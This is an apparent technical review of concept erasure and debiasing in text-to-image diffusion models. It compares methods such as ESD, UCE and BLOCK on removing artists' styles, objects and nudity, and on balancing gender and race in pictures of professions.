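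Two of the ensembles were trained on artworks, with everything by one artist treated as a single item. Removing Robert Campin's works from the training data considerably changed one picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. For another picture, from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the generated picture largely the same. Visual similarity to an artist's work is therefore weak evidence that the work influenced a picture. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann says courts will need other ways to assess copying.

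Dai and Gifford checked several other explanations for the decay. One was that removing an item might matter less in a larger training set simply because the item makes up a smaller share of it. But the decay also appeared when they divided the data into 96 parts, whatever the size of the training set, and removed one. It appeared again in a small test on handwritten digits, in which they retrained 1,280 models from scratch, each without one image.

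Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* that switching off components leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining would. The reduction in size probably adds some change of its own, so it is unlikely to explain why the changes were small.

"Unattributable" usually means that the picture changed little, not that it stayed identical. In a test with black-and-white digits, where two pictures can match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 stayed identical under every removal. Models with very large training sets can still copy training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work that found near-identical copies at a rate of about one in a million.

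### Removing an artist's works and removing a style

Dai and Gifford suggest that the decay happens because models learn features that are spread redundantly across their training data. If so, leaving out one artist's pictures may not remove the artist's style, because the model could learn much of it from imitators, parodies and similar artists. Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai thought a model trained without any of Hockney's work might still generate something like it if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data, but called this scenario speculative.

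However, the study doesn't show that a prompt naming an artist would still work after that artist was removed from the training data. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts only on photographs of faces, not on artists' styles. An artist's name depends more on captions than brushwork does, so without the artist's captioned pictures, the name might lose its meaning for the model while a description of the style still worked. The study also removed one artist at a time, and leaving out a whole school of painters could have a much larger effect.

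Erasure is still possible despite attribution decay, because UCE and ESD need only the concept's name, not the pictures the model learned it from. The ESD paper also distinguishes erasing a style from finding those pictures, because a model may have learned the style from a large and unknown part of its training data.

The two approaches therefore suit different requests. An artist who doesn't want a company to use their work at all needs a model trained without it, even if most generated pictures would look the same. If the artist objects to imitation, the model needs to stop producing the style, whichever pictures it learned the style from. Erasure meets only the second request, since the edited model started from weights that the artist's work helped to train.

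Murata and colleagues, mainly at Sony, designed models that can meet the first request exactly. They keep a base model fixed and train a small separate component on each contributor's data. After they delete a component, the model generates exactly the pictures it would have generated if it had been built without that contributor's data. Removing a contributor mainly changed the pictures that had relied on that contributor's data.

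This differs from attribution decay partly because each component learns from one source alone, and because the tests used virtual artists and invented characters, for which other sources offer few substitutes. The guarantee covers only the added components, so anything the base model had already learned about an artist remains. The guarantee does not apply to models trained on all their data together, such as Stable Diffusion.

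## Which styles, objects and unsafe images have been removed, and how completely?

Most published results on removal come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On that model, ESD and UCE removed most single objects and much of a named artist's style, but left between a sixth and a half of the nudity, depending on the method and the test. Results on newer models such as Flux vary more. The style results for Flux are also hard to interpret, because the unedited model often fails to draw the requested style.

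### Five artists, rated by people

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x, the cross-attention variant of ESD, on five subjects that Stable Diffusion was known to imitate: the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*.

Thirteen people judged the results, giving about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by one artist and a sixth picture, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. That picture was either a real work by the artist, a real work by a similar artist (such as Jean Giraud for Kilian Eng), or an image from Stable Diffusion, with or without a removal method.

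The study also covered two methods that leave the weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion was given the artist's name as the unwanted concept. Negative prompting replaced the empty prompt with the artist's name, so that guidance steered away from it.

| Method | Pictures naming the removed artist | Pictures naming another artist |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |
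| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |

Real works by the artist averaged 3.85 and real works by the similar artist averaged 3.16, so the unedited model's imitations were about as convincing as the similar artist's work. After editing with ESD-x, participants almost always chose the lowest rating. Ratings for pictures prompted with other artists' names fell by 0.29 points, which is close to the study's margin of error. The negative prompt lowered the ratings for other artists nearly as much as for the removed one.

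The rating for ESD-x is also far below the rating for a similar artist. This fits its training target, which steers the model away from the style and not just towards ordinary art. But a good painting in a different style and a spoiled picture would both score 1, so the rating can't show what replaced the style. The sample pictures in the ESD paper mostly keep the subject and layout of the originals, which suggests that damage is not the main reason for the low score.

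Across these five subjects and five famous painters, ESD-x changed pictures in the removed style by an average LPIPS distance of 0.38 and pictures in other styles by 0.21. The side effects were therefore smaller than the intended change, but not negligible.

ESD can also target a single painting when trained on an image of it instead of an artist's name. Gandikota and colleagues removed *The Starry Night* this way with little visible effect on the rest of Van Gogh's style. But removing several paintings began to change other artworks the model had memorized.

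### UCE, Concept Ablation and SDD

Gandikota and colleagues later compared UCE with ESD-x, Concept Ablation and safe self-distillation (SDD), another method that fine-tunes cross-attention. They removed artists' styles one at a time and in groups. In their sample pictures, UCE and ESD-x clearly removed the styles, while Concept Ablation and SDD became less effective as the number of artists grew.

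This comparison is weaker evidence of removal than the ESD study because it includes no human ratings and no numerical score for the removed artists. The researchers also limited how long the other methods could train on groups of artists, since longer training damaged the models. Concept Ablation had 1,000 steps in total, or 20 per artist for 50 artists, whereas its developers had suggested 100 per concept. This limit may partly explain its weaker removal.

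UCE's advantage is better documented for artists whose styles should not have changed. The researchers gave UCE a list of artists to preserve, then measured the change in pictures in the styles of artists who were neither on that list nor among those removed. UCE changed these pictures less than the other three methods did, as measured by LPIPS.

Concept Ablation worked well in its developers' own tests. Kumari and colleagues removed the styles of Van Gogh, Claude Monet, Salvador Dalí and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, using general painting styles as the anchor. They also redirected four characters to broader categories: Grumpy Cat to "cat", Snoopy to "dog", Nemo to "fish" and R2D2 to "robot". They used CLIP to classify each picture as closer to the removed concept or to the anchor. For all eight concepts, CLIP classified fewer pictures as closer to the removed concept after the edit, and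 related concepts changed little. Some damage was still visible, for example in pictures in Monet's style after Van Gogh's was removed.

Kumari and colleagues' clearest result concerns copies of particular images. Stable Diffusion had memorized some training pictures and reproduced them almost exactly when given the original caption. They chose eight such captions and trained the model to respond to each as it did to reworded versions that produced different pictures. This reduced the share of generated pictures that closely matched the memorized image from 60.1% to 0.3%. A copy-detection program compared the pictures with one known image, so the result doesn't depend on a judgment about style. Training the whole U-Net worked best for this task.

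### Why is style harder to score than an object?

It is easier to measure whether an object has been removed than whether a style has. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can usually detect whether a picture contains a church, but styles overlap and people disagree about them. In the ESD study, real works by a similar artist scored only 0.69 points lower than real works by the artist whose style was being removed, so no particular rating shows that a style is gone.

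Automatic measures have other weaknesses. The CLIP score compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, so it falls when a style disappears but also when the picture loses its subject or turns into noise. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) reports an extreme case in which UCE, after 100 successive removals, produced damaged pictures whatever the prompt. Its CLIP scores for the removed concepts were among the lowest, normally a sign of success, but the scores for concepts that should have remained had fallen by a similar amount.

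Other researchers use a classifier trained to recognize artists. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) checks whether the removed artist is among such a classifier's top one, three or five guesses. This separates style from subject better than a CLIP score does, but it works only for artists in the classifier's training data and for pictures similar enough to that data.

The choice of test can change which method appears best. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues removed five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to match each picture to a set of labels for each artist. The table gives the share of pictures that still matched the removed artist. Their own closed-form method, Double Projections, is like *SPEED* in allowing only weight changes that have no effect on the concepts in the preservation set.

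| Removed artist | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Warhol | 86.0% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Caravaggio | 82.0% | 23.3% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Pablo Picasso | 81.5% | 40.5% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Rembrandt | 85.0% | 18.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Van Gogh | 63.0% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Average | 79.5% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 11.7% |

Picasso's style was the hardest to remove with all three methods. ESD removed styles least completely of the five methods in the full comparison, two of which are not shown here. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), however, which scores pictures by their similarity to the prompt, describes ESD as relatively strong at removing styles. Both papers report that ESD harmed other pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' test, recognition of the other artists fell by 8.8 percentage points after ESD and 1.1 after UCE.

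### Ten kinds of object

Many papers test object removal on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes from the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues removed one class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures of each class and ran them through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They compared UCE with ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention. They gave UCE no preservation set.

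The first three columns of figures show how often the classifier recognized the removed object in that test. The last column comes from a later test of UCE by Zhang and colleagues.

| Removed object | Unedited | ESD-u | UCE | UCE, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chain saw | 66.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
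| Gas pump | 75.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 78.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| English springer (a dog) | 92.5% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 56.0% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 7.8% |

UCE's weak cases in the original test were garbage trucks and churches. ESD-u had much more trouble with churches. It often removed typical details, such as crosses and tinted windows, but left the building. It also sometimes removed only the ribs of a parachute.

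UCE also did less damage than ESD-u to the nine classes meant to be kept. The classifier recognized them in 79.8% of pictures after UCE, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model and 63.2% after ESD-u. Removing the French horn with ESD-u did the most damage, cutting recognition of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. When the researchers removed all ten classes at once with UCE, average recognition of those classes fell to 4.0%, while the CLIP score on everyday COCO captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02.

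In the later test, UCE no longer removed objects more completely than ESD. Zhang and colleagues treated near-identical labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player", as one class. This raised recognition of the unedited model's cassette players from 15.6% to 78%, so the original test had probably missed many of them. On average, UCE left 7.8% of the removed objects recognizable and ESD left 7.2%. UCE still preserved the other classes better, with a loss of 6.7 percentage points compared with 19.5 for ESD. Double Projections did better than both methods on both measures, leaving 0.8% of the removed objects recognizable, with a loss of 2.4 points in the other classes.

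Most of UCE's average in the later test comes from golf balls, which the classifier still recognized in 56% of pictures. Zhang and colleagues redirected "golf ball" to "sphere", and a sphere is easy to mistake for a ball. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Double Projections also used "sphere" and left no recognizable golf balls. A result for one object can therefore depend heavily on how the researchers set up the edit, even when the formula is the same.

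### Nudity and violence

In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues tested nudity removal with the I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector. UCE, which mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt, reduced detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

ESD-x and UCE, which both change cross-attention, gave similar results. This fits the ESD paper's advice to use ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

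ESD-u also changed ordinary pictures more than UCE did. On COCO captions, pictures differed from the unedited model's by an LPIPS of 0.12 after UCE, 0.18 after ESD-x and 0.23 after ESD-u. The CLIP score fell from 31.32 before editing to 31.26 after UCE and 30.45 after ESD-u. ESD-u did better on FID against real photographs, where lower is better, with 14.16 to UCE's 14.84. These results are compatible because an edited model's picture can differ from the original and be just as realistic.

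The UCE paper also tested a single model that combined edits for artists, professions and nudity. Nudity detections fell by 58%, more than with the nudity edit alone. The other edits weren't meant to reduce nudity, so the extra reduction may be a side effect of changing the model more.

ESD-u reduced detections by 83% in its own paper, from 796 to 134, but by 64% in the UCE paper, although both papers used the same prompts and detector. This difference is larger than the one between UCE and ESD-u in the UCE paper, so small gaps between methods tested in separate papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

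The ESD paper also measured the cost of stronger removal, using larger values of η:

| η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 83% to 92% made the loss on unrelated objects almost five times as large. Gandikota and colleagues recommend choosing η based on the application.

Removing nudity also reduced other unsafe content, but by different amounts. As measured by Q16 and NudeNet together, ESD-u trained on the word "nudity" reduced the share of inappropriate images from 35% to 16% for the sexual prompts in I2P and from 34% to 16% for the harassment prompts, but only from 43% to 37% for the violent ones. Training ESD-u on a long list of unsafe terms reduced the figure for violence to 24%, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 14%. The UCE paper reports that UCE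 removed several kinds of unsafe content at once more effectively than ESD-u did.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux

UCE led in early tests but no longer leads in 2026 results on newer models. Kumar and colleagues tested methods on Flux by generating pictures from prompts that name the removed concept. The removal rate is the share of these pictures in which a classifier does not find the concept. UCE reached 67.4% for styles and 87.5% for objects, while BLOCK, their method of replacing the layer where text enters, reached 88.6% and 93.2%.

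The researchers took their tasks from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, but could not use its style classifier. The benchmark was designed around Stable Diffusion 1.5. On unedited pictures from newer models, the classifier identified the requested style in only 4.0% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2.1% from Flux, compared with 2% for random guessing. With that classifier, a method that did nothing would seem to remove almost every style. The object classifier still worked, with an accuracy above 90% on both models.

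Kumar and colleagues instead used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and reduced the list to ten styles, including Van Gogh, pop art and watercolour. LLaVA detected the requested style in 62.1% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 31.8% of those from the unedited Flux. The models would therefore score removal rates of 37.9% and 68.2% without any edit, and the table includes these rates for comparison.

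| Model | Method | Style removal rate | Object removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No edit | 37.9% | 5.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | LocoEdit | 41.5% | 37.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | UCE | 61.8% | 84.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | EraseAnything | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | BLOCK | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Flux | No edit | 68.2% | 4.7% |
| Flux | LocoEdit | 66.5% | 35.8% |
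| Flux | UCE | 67.4% | 87.5% |
| Flux | BLOCK | 88.6% | 93.2% |

On Flux, UCE and LocoEdit score slightly below the unedited model on styles, so by this measure neither removed any style on average. UCE's style edits did, however, reduce the share of pictures in which LLaVA recognized the object from 95.3% to 76.6%. BLOCK reduced the share of pictures with the requested style from 31.8% to 11.4%, while objects remained recognizable in 96.4%.

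The object results are easier to trust because both unedited models drew the requested object about 95% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed more objects than BLOCK but preserved the other objects less well (82.2% for UCE, 93.0% for BLOCK).

LLaVA's style labels are also uncertain. It had to assign every picture to exactly one of the ten styles, so a picture with Van Gogh's brushwork would count as a successful removal if LLaVA labelled it impressionist. To check the labels, two people looked at 100 pictures, ten for each style. Both saw the intended style in 89 of them, and LLaVA agreed on 84 of those. This measures how often LLaVA misses a style that people see, but not how often it reports one that is absent. The sample was also probably not typical of Flux, because both people saw the intended style in so many of the pictures.

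LocoEdit did better on Infinity, the generator that builds a picture piece by piece, than on these two models. Infinity keeps its text vectors fixed, as LocoEdit's original search for layers requires. On the smaller Infinity-2B, LocoEdit removed 81.3% of styles and 85.7% of objects, compared with 68.6% and 72.5% for UCE. It also did better than UCE on the larger Infinity-8B. This suggests that LocoEdit's failure on Flux was largely due to the adapted search and the changing text vectors. BLOCK removed more than either method on both versions of Infinity.

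A closed-form edit can also work well on Flux without BLOCK's trained transcoder. Zhang and colleagues applied UCE and Double Projections to the model's embedding layers, so that the edit took effect before the attention blocks, and removed the ten Imagenette objects one at a time. A classifier recognized 90.6% of the objects before editing, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after Double Projections. UCE's rate was higher mostly because the classifier still recognized many golf balls (76%), gas pumps (73%) and churches (63%). Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on different objects with a different classifier, so these results don't show whether Double Projections or BLOCK is better.

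### Nudity on Flux

Kumar and colleagues report the number of nudity detections on I2P and the FID for Flux. They include EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method that its developers describe as the first designed for flow-based models such as Flux.

| Method | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 605 | 21.32 |
| LocoEdit | 335 | 26.68 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 |
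| BLOCK | 153 | 22.78 |

UCE removed more nudity than EraseAnything but had the worst FID of all. *Differential Vector Erasure* lists these same counts and FID values for UCE and unedited Flux, so they probably come from a single test. It also reports that the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56 after UCE, whereas UCE's nudity edit had barely changed the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the reduction in nudity on Flux may therefore have happened because the edited model followed prompts less closely in general.

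The setup of UCE on Flux may account for some of this damage. *GEM* (2026) describes UCE as fast and simple but subject to architectural constraints, and its tests redirect "nudity" to "fully dressed", whereas Kumar and colleagues used the empty token. The starting count also varies between papers. *HyperErase* (2026) reports 710 detections for unedited Flux on the same benchmark, compared with 605 here. BLOCK's lead of 46 detections over EraseAnything is smaller than that difference, and EraseAnything kept the FID closer to the original.

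## Can an edit correct biased associations?

Debiasing is harder than erasure because it aims for a proportion, which can't be measured from a single picture. The editing formula doesn't predict what share of the pictures will show women, so researchers have to generate pictures and count how many do.

Those counts are noisy. In samples of 100 pictures, a perfectly balanced model would draw between 40 and 60 women about 19 times out of 20. Estimating the share to within five percentage points takes about 400 pictures.

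### Shifting an assumption with TIME

Orgad and colleagues treated the gender of a profession as an assumption, like the colour of roses. For each of 35 professions, they paired a plain prompt, such as "a CEO", with one that named the gender less common in the model's pictures, such as "a female CEO". For each profession, they then searched for a value of λ, which controls the strength of the edit, that brought the pictures for prompts such as "A photo of a CEO" close to an even gender split.

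The test used five other prompts per profession, such as "a CEO laughing", and CLIP classified each figure as male or female. The table shows the percentage of figures classified as female for six professions. The last column shows the results for one model that received all 35 edits at once, with a single λ.

| Profession | Unedited | Edited alone | All edited together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
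| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Average deviation, all 35 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

For CEOs, the edited model's deviation from an even split is (50 − 35.2)/50, or about 0.30. Even an unbiased method would not average zero with samples of only 40 pictures. When the researchers added "male" or "female" to the prompts at random and used the unedited model, the average deviation was still 0.14, about what chance alone would produce.

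Editing each profession alone removed about half of the measured bias, but it left teachers and lawyers with an imbalance in the opposite direction. The share of women fell only from 100% to 92% for nurses, while for designers it fell from a balanced 52% to 34%.

One likely reason is that the researchers tuned λ on a single wording. The share of women depends heavily on the wording, so an edit that balances one prompt can leave another far from balanced. "A painting of a designer" produced 76% women, but "a designer laughing" produced 16%.

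Editing one profession also affected others. An edit that made software developers more often female in the images did the same to CEOs, and this effect tended to be stronger between professions with the same stereotype. Orgad and colleagues call it debatable whether this spillover is unwelcome, but it makes many professions hard to control together. Editing all 35 at once reduced the average deviation only from 0.57 to 0.48.

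Prompts that specified a gender mostly still worked. After edits towards men, prompts for a woman in the profession produced women 99.7% of the time. After edits towards women, prompts for a man produced men 88.4% of the time, down from 94%. A model with a debiased "physician" also drew only women for "a pregnant doctor". Adding a random gender to every prompt is simpler and gave a better average, but it would sometimes change "a pregnant doctor" to "a pregnant male doctor".

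### UCE: generate, count and edit again

UCE gives each attribute in a profession's target output, such as "male" or "female", its own weight α. Gandikota and colleagues find the weights with a loop:

1. The program generates pictures for every profession on the edit list.
2. CLIP classifies the pictures, which gives the current share of each attribute.
3. The program compares these shares with the desired ones. If all are within five percentage points, it moves the profession to the preservation set.
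4. For each remaining profession, it sets the attribute weights in proportion to the gaps and computes new target keys and values.
5. It applies UCE's formula to the current weights and returns to the first step, until the edit list is empty.

Suppose the model draws women in 11% of its pictures of doctors and the desired share is 50%. The gap is 39 points, so the program adds 0.39η of "female" to the target and subtracts 0.39η of "male", where η is a step size. If the next batch contains 35% women, the next step is 0.15η. At 46%, "doctor" is finished. (The published pseudocode subtracts the desired share from the current one, which with a positive η would make the bias worse. This is probably a sign error.)

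Moving "doctor" to the preservation set limits interference from later edits. The program also stops generating pictures of doctors, which saves time. But it never checks finished professions again, so if later edits move one away from the desired share, the program won't correct it.

Most of the time goes into generating pictures. The first round alone needs 50 pictures for each of 35 professions, or 1,750 in total. At two seconds per picture, that would take almost an hour.

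### How close did UCE come to an even split?

Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on 35 professions from WinoBias, a dataset of occupations with gender stereotypes. The table gives the deviation from an even split, measured on 250 pictures per profession. "TIME with preservation" is TIME with UCE's preservation term added.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | TIME with preservation | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
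| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

An average of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 17 to 83, and 0.22 to a split of 39 to 61, so UCE removed about two thirds of the measured imbalance. Adding the preservation term to TIME lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.31, and the rest of UCE's procedure lowered it from 0.31 to 0.22. The preservation term therefore accounts for more than half of UCE's improvement over TIME. For analysts, TIME with preservation did better than UCE.

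The loop accepts a profession once it is within five percentage points of the target, a deviation of at most 0.10, but the final average deviation was 0.22. Interference from later edits and chance in the smaller batches the loop uses could each explain part of the difference. UCE also made some professions less balanced than before, including counselors, whose deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a later closed-form method, did slightly better than UCE. Like *SPEED* and Double Projections, it restricts the edit to changes that have no effect on the preserved concepts. Across five professions, its average deviation was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for UCE in the same test. ACE did clearly better on doctors (0.12 against 0.23) and analysts (0.12 against 0.25), and tied with UCE on sheriffs. This is only modest evidence of an improvement, because five professions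 are a small sample and are the same five that the UCE paper lists in its main table.

### Two genders, and race judged by eye

These scores depend on CLIP, which had to label every figure as male or female. Both research teams acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people. They chose not to add a third category because teaching a model what non-binary people look like could create new stereotypes.

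UCE uses CLIP both to decide when a profession is balanced during its editing loop and to test the final result. If CLIP tends to label women in hard hats as men, for instance, the loop will add too many women and the test will still show a balanced result. A different classifier or human raters would give a more independent check.

Gandikota and colleagues report no numbers for race because they considered automatic classification too unreliable. They judged sample pictures by eye instead. The edited model's pictures showed a visibly wider range of people, but a few samples are not enough to tell how close it came to its target. Measuring race remains a problem in newer work. *Debias Anything* (2026) corrects its scores on photographs of faces for known classifier errors, except for race, because the data has no race labels to correct against.

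Attributes also bring other biases with them. The prompt "a black person" produced 48 men in 100 pictures, but "a native american person" produced 96. An edit that makes pictures of a profession more racially diverse can therefore also make them more male. For example, if Native Americans make up a fifth of the pictures and are 96% male, while everyone else is evenly split, 59% of all the pictures will show men.

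Ordinary words have similar effects. "Person" produced men in 50 of 100 pictures, but "successful person" produced them in 88. Debiasing a list of professions does not directly correct the bias associated with "successful", which users can combine with any profession on the list.

### Independent tests of UCE

Two other research groups tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared it with their own methods. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, generated 160 pictures for each of 36 WinoBias occupations. They used plain prompts as well as prompts that added a suitable background, such as a hospital for a nurse. Their score takes the group whose share is furthest from equal and computes

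|share − 1/n| / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of groups. With two groups, this is the same as the deviation above. The last column is their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA).

| Attribute and prompts | Unedited | UCE | EFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, plain | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gender, with background | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Race, plain | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Race, with background | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
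| Gender and race, plain | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Gender and race, with background | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

UCE reduced every kind of bias but worked less well when the prompt also described a background. This is probably because UCE shifts a word like "nurse" by the same amount in every prompt, so a few extra words can change the balance of attributes in the pictures. EFA instead chooses an attribute at random for each picture and uses a small trained network to add it through the cross-attention layers. The random choice sets the proportions, so they don't depend on the prompt's wording.

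UCE's score of 0.16 for gender and race together doesn't rule out that some combinations were missing altogether. Two genders and four races make eight groups, and a model that drew only four of them, in equal numbers, would score 0.14. EFA's score of 0.03 does rule out missing groups for a typical occupation, because it means every group was within about three percentage points of an equal 12.5% share.

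The edits also changed things other than people. For the prompt "face of successful man with his house", UCE increased the number of Black and Indian men but also altered the houses. Park and colleagues found that earlier methods linked some racial groups with run-down homes, replacing one stereotype with another that counting faces would not reveal. UCE's gender edit also affected pictures without people. On nearly 15,000 captions of such scenes, the FID between the edited and original models' pictures was 11.65 for UCE, compared with 0.23 for EFA.

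Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) ran the second test in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, with 500 pictures each of nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists. They used FairFace, a classifier trained on faces, instead of CLIP. Their score also measures the distance from equal shares, but on a different scale from the others. Their own method is CO-ALIGN.

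| Attribute | Unedited | UCE | CO-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.032 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.579 | 0.054 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.207 | 0.043 |

UCE removed about a quarter of the gender bias in this test, compared with half in Park and colleagues' test with plain prompts and two thirds in the original UCE paper. The tests used different occupations and classifiers, so it is not clear which figure is most typical. But the effect on gender bias was smaller in both outside tests than in the original one.

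CO-ALIGN uses gradient training to change the text encoder until "nurse" is as close to "male nurse" as to "female nurse", and then makes a similar change in the cross-attention layers. Mansi and colleagues argue that changing only one of these parts leaves them mismatched, and that this is why methods such as UCE produced more pictures that failed to show the requested occupation.

The argument is not entirely convincing for UCE. Its edit is equivalent to changing the text embeddings just before they enter cross-attention, so it can correct a bias that comes from the text encoder. The pictures may have failed simply because the edit pushed some embeddings too far from anything the network had learned to draw.

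### Debiasing without changing the weights

Much recent work corrects biased associations while the model generates a picture. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) still uses least squares, but applies it to the text embedding. It compares the cross-attention outputs for a plain prompt, such as one about a doctor, with those for a prompt that names the less common gender. It then solves for the value vector that would make the plain prompt's outputs match the other prompt's, and converts that vector into a change to the embedding of "doctor".

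The change needed for "doctor" was similar to the one needed for "firefighter", so Lee and Kim average the change over several prompts and add the same vector to any profession. The method needs no list of professions, and in a picture of several people a user can apply it to just one of them.

Correcting two attributes together is also difficult for these methods. *RespoDiff* (2025) trains separate components for gender and race. Using both weakened the gender correction more than the race correction. Making the gender component slightly stronger and the race component slightly weaker restored the gender correction almost to its earlier level, with little effect on the race correction. UCE's loop could make a similar adjustment, since it can give each attribute its own weight.

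Newer models still need such corrections. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) generated 100 pictures for each of several professions with Flux and found severe gender bias for carpenters and judges, among others. Adding attribute vectors to the text embedding made the pictures more diverse without changing the model.

An edit like UCE's may work less well in models that use joint attention, such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both models in *FairFlow*. In Stable Diffusion 3, they compared a prompt that named only an occupation with versions that added a stereotypical or an opposite attribute. The text vectors for the plain prompt soon moved closer to the stereotypical version, which Chen and colleagues attribute to feedback from the unfinished picture. If they are right, an edit that balances the text at the start could lose some of its effect in later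 layers.

Their method therefore adjusts the image tokens instead. They found that four layers in Flux and six in Stable Diffusion 3 had the most influence on gender and race. FairFlow adds a learned vector at those layers during the early denoising steps. According to Chen and colleagues, this improved the balance of gender, race and their combinations in both models. They compared it with a fine-tuning method and three methods that change the prompt or its embedding. They didn't compare it with a closed-form edit, so the results don't show how well UCE's loop would debias either model.

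### Who chooses the ratio?

UCE takes the desired shares as an input, so whoever edits the model chooses them for everyone who uses it. Nearly all the tests aim for equal shares, which makes results easy to compare, but this target is a value judgement, not a technical requirement.

The main argument for an even split is that a prompt for "a doctor" gives no reason to prefer either gender. Orgad and colleagues also worry that biased pictures will reinforce stereotypes as companies use these models in marketing and media. An even split has a practical advantage too, because it doesn't depend on statistics that differ between countries and go out of date.

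An alternative is to match the real workforce. Pictures would then reflect the world more accurately, but they would also repeat its inequalities. Unedited models don't reliably match the workforce. A list based on US labour statistics describes tailors as stereotypically female, but Stable Diffusion drew women in only 26% of its pictures of tailors. Another target is the proportions in the training data. Mansi and colleagues argue that models exaggerate the imbalances they learn from, so this target would remove the exaggeration and leave the original imbalance.

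For some prompts, an even split would be wrong. Chen and colleagues mention that Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate results. An edit to "soldier" could cause the same problem, since it would also affect prompts about a particular historical army. The tests on professions don't cover such prompts.

Equal shares also depend on how researchers define the groups. For race, Gandikota and colleagues list White, Black, American Indian, Native American and Asian. "American Indian" and "Native American" usually refer to the same people, so equal shares would give them two fifths of the pictures. Park and colleagues use White, Black, Asian and Indian, which gives each group a quarter and leaves out Native Americans. *Debias Anything* applies the same rule to eyeglasses, aiming for glasses on half of all faces,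 a target few people would defend as fair.

The choice of target also changes how biased a model appears. *FairGen* (2024) gave the same unedited model a bias score of 0.424 against an even split of men and women, and 0.847 against a target of 20% men and 80% women.

People who disagree about the ratio may prefer a method that lets them adjust it. With EFA or FairFlow, a company can change how often it applies each attribute without new training, while with UCE it has to run the loop again and store another copy of the edited weights.

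## How many concepts can be removed before other images suffer?

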